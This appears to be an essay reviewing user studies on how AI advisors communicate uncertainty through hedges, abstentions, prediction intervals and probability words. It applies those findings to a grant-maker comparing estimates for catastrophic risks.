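A hedge on every answer can improve users' calibration. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, but users give each one an 80% chance of being right. If a standard disclaimer lowers this to 50%, users are perfectly calibrated, but they still can't tell which answers are right.

Steyvers and colleagues found the same difference with real users. In the experiment with varied wording, the researchers paired every question with each wording about equally often, so the wording carried no information about which answers were right. Users' discrimination between right and wrong answers was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and the hedge. When the researchers counted only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence, discrimination rose to between 0.65 and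 0.69.

Suppose an AI advisor adds "this estimate is highly uncertain" to its figures for catastrophes A (asteroids), B and C, when the warning is accurate for C but not for A. A grant-maker who discounts all three figures equally loses good information about asteroids and still doesn't know how poor the evidence about C is. Separate ranges for A, B and C would show how much more uncertain the figure for C is.

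Hedges can also vary for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jackson and colleagues in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. If advisors do the same with catastrophes, a frightened user who asks about extinction could get less explanation of the odds than a calm user who asks about a minor flood.

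### When the AI declines to answer

Developers often assume that when an AI abstains, people decide as they would have without it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 259 US clinicians. Each read nine cases of patients with acute breathing failure, which can have any combination of three causes, each with its own treatment. They had no AI for the first three cases. For the other six, one group saw an AI's score for every cause, while the other saw "the model defers to you" in place of the scores that were wrong and a few that were right. The table covers only decisions where the AI's score was one the researchers would withhold.

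| | No AI | Score shown | AI abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given, as a share of cases not needing them | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed, as a share of cases needing them | 31% | 41% | 42% |

When the AI abstained, the extra unneeded treatments disappeared but the extra missed treatments did not. Clinicians seem to have taken an abstention about a cause as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though all of them had first confirmed that an AI that abstains "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Alternatively, the causes with visible scores may have come to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in their practice and by 2 points among those who had, but the experienced group also differed in age, sex and profession.

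The same thing could happen with a partial answer about catastrophes. If an AI advisor gives figures for asteroids and pandemics but declines to give one for loss of control over AI, a grant-maker may conclude that loss of control is the smallest of the three risks. Nobody has tested this, but the clinicians made a similar mistake despite an explicit warning.

Abstaining can also affect how people treat the advice they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight personal finance decisions with help from an AI. The AI advised one group on every decision. For the other group, it displayed "No advice available" on two of the first six. On the last two decisions, both groups got advice that differed from their first choice or, if that choice was poor, corrected it.

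Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest, those whose AI had sometimes abstained followed its later advice 53.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% for those whose AI advised every time. Among everyone else, acceptance was 68.1% with abstentions and 73.4% without, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI advised every time, the self-rated experts' acceptance declined over the session. The abstentions seem to have prevented this decline without making them keener on advice. Self-rated experts whose AI sometimes abstained also reported less mental effort. Wolczynski and colleagues think this partly explains their higher acceptance, but estimate that it accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points.

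This result doesn't justify abstaining more. The AI's advice was always sound, so following it more often could do no harm, whereas following a poor estimate for C could. The AI also abstained at random, although participants had read that it would advise when it judged its input useful. An advisor could therefore keep experts' attention by sometimes staying silent, even if its silences were unrelated to the evidence.

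A real model's abstentions can be a poor guide to which questions call for abstaining. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) compared a medical model's abstentions with human judgments on questions from which researchers had removed information. The reported percentages fit a sample of 49 questions, of which the human judges thought 38 called for abstaining. The model abstained on seven, and the judges agreed with five of those, about as many as if the seven had been picked at random.

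### Scores, intervals and lists for professionals

Studies of professionals who see an AI's uncertainty are mostly small, and none of those described here included policymakers. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw a model's classifications of blood cells, each with an uncertainty score. They agreed with the wrong classifications in 12 of 30 responses. The researchers had deliberately included wrong classifications with low uncertainty scores, which would have misled an expert who trusted the scores, yet they take the result as proof that scores alone don't prevent overreliance.

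In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) had 12 ward managers and four nurses at a hospital use forecasts of how many staff a ward would need, with and without a shaded band for the 95% prediction interval. Nearly everyone could identify the days that needed action, but they did badly when asked which days had the most or least uncertain forecasts. They averaged 0.31 and 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly named days, although an information button explained that a wider band meant more uncertainty.

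The bands lowered participants' confidence in their decisions from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale, while their performance on the other questions hardly changed. When participants could also compare earlier forecasts with what had happened, their confidence averaged 4.44, but with 16 people that partial recovery could be due to chance. Comparing earlier forecasts with outcomes is not possible for C.

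An AI can also return a prediction set, a list of possible answers that contains the right one in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. The partial ranking of A, B and C resembles such a list because it rules out A as the most probable catastrophe and leaves B and C. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) concludes that researchers lack a clear account of how these sets affect decisions, and that even the best way to use one isn't well defined. This is partly because a list of two answers doesn't show whether one is much more likely than the other.

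Prediction sets can also include answers that experts would dismiss. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, the sets reliably contained the right diagnosis but often added unlikely ones. The promise that sets will contain the right answer 90% of the time comes from checking the method on comparable cases with known answers, which don't exist for human extinction.

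### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Developers and experts may worry that people will stop trusting an advisor that admits uncertainty. But trust in a particular answer is different from trust in the source, and hedges clearly reduce trust in the answer. In the puzzle experiment, the well-placed hedges lowered participants' ratings of how confident the AI sounded from 85.7 to 58.5 out of 100. This was an improvement, because most of the AI's moves were wrong.

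There is less evidence that hedging reduces trust in the advisor. Rollwagen and colleagues found no significant change on a trust questionnaire when they added the uncertainty bands, although a study of 16 people could easily miss a moderate effect. Wolczynski and colleagues found no evidence that abstaining changed the self-rated experts' confidence in the AI's recommendations. Similarly, in flood experiments by Jenkins and colleagues, forecasters who gave a range lost no more credibility than those who gave a single number.

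In the same flood experiments, saying "unlikely" damaged credibility more than giving a number did. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, asked whether people simply prefer numbers. In two experiments with 258 and 601 people, some participants read a financial advisor's forecast that a stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially or had "about a 20% chance" of doing so (25% in the second experiment). Others read that a substantial rise was "likely" or had a 70% or 75% chance. Everyone then learned the outcome and judged the advisor.

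When an advisor gave a stock a low chance of rising and it rose anyway, the advisor kept more credibility if the forecast had been a number ("a 20% chance") than if it had been a word ("unlikely"). When the stock fell, the advisor who had said "unlikely" gained more credibility. For high probabilities, the format made no difference. Collins and Mandel's explanation is that "unlikely" sounds like a recommendation not to buy, which then turns out to be good or bad, while "a 20% chance" leaves the choice more open. People judged the advisor much more by whether this implied advice turned out to be good than by how close the stated probability was to the outcome.

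If this carries over from stocks to catastrophes, trying to be trusted could lead an advisor to report badly. Suppose C's probability is 5%. In 95 cases out of 100, C doesn't happen, and the advisor that said "unlikely" ends up more credible than the one that said "5%", despite giving a vaguer answer. Collins and Mandel recommend that experts separate forecasts from advice, using numbers for the forecasts and reasoned arguments for the advice.

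An advisor that is honest about its uncertainty may still lose users to a more confident one. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites an argument by Yona and colleagues that people can still trust a source with imperfect knowledge if it is honest about its uncertainty. This is plausible, but the experiments above don't test it, because no participant could switch to another advisor.

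### When nobody finds out who was right

In the quiz and puzzle experiments, researchers had an answer key, so they could check which hedges were in the right place. C has no answer key, and a model that hedges well on trivia may not hedge well on C. Even in the puzzle experiments, the model's uncertainty rose when instructions became vaguer but barely rose when there were more look-alikes.

Users also have no way to learn how far to trust an advisor on catastrophes. According to Poelitz and colleagues, Rechkemmer and Yin found in 2022 that people's acceptance of a model's answers depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the model's stated confidence. A grant-maker who can't observe an advisor's accuracy on catastrophes may rely more on its wording, including the length of its explanation. Or they may judge by how often the advisor has been right about other things, which is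 a poor guide to its estimates of rare events. The finance experiment is closest to the grant-maker's situation in this respect, because its participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right. But they spent only about 15 minutes on familiar kinds of decision, and every question had two good answers.

The hedges in the quiz and puzzle experiments were about whether an answer was correct. With a catastrophe, "I'm not sure" is more ambiguous. A reader might take it to mean that the catastrophe probably won't happen, that its probability could be anywhere in a wide range, or that the advisor is not very good. Researchers could test the effect of different hedges by inventing several catastrophes, some with good evidence and some with poor evidence. Half the participants would see the same disclaimer on every estimate, and half would see ranges that widen as the evidence gets worse.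 The researchers could then compare how the two groups divide a budget among the catastrophes.

The grant-maker has more options than the people in the quiz. Those who recognised a doubtful answer could only pick another, and they usually picked a wrong one. A grant-maker who recognises that the evidence about C is poor can respond without knowing the right probability, by paying for research on C or splitting the money between B and C.
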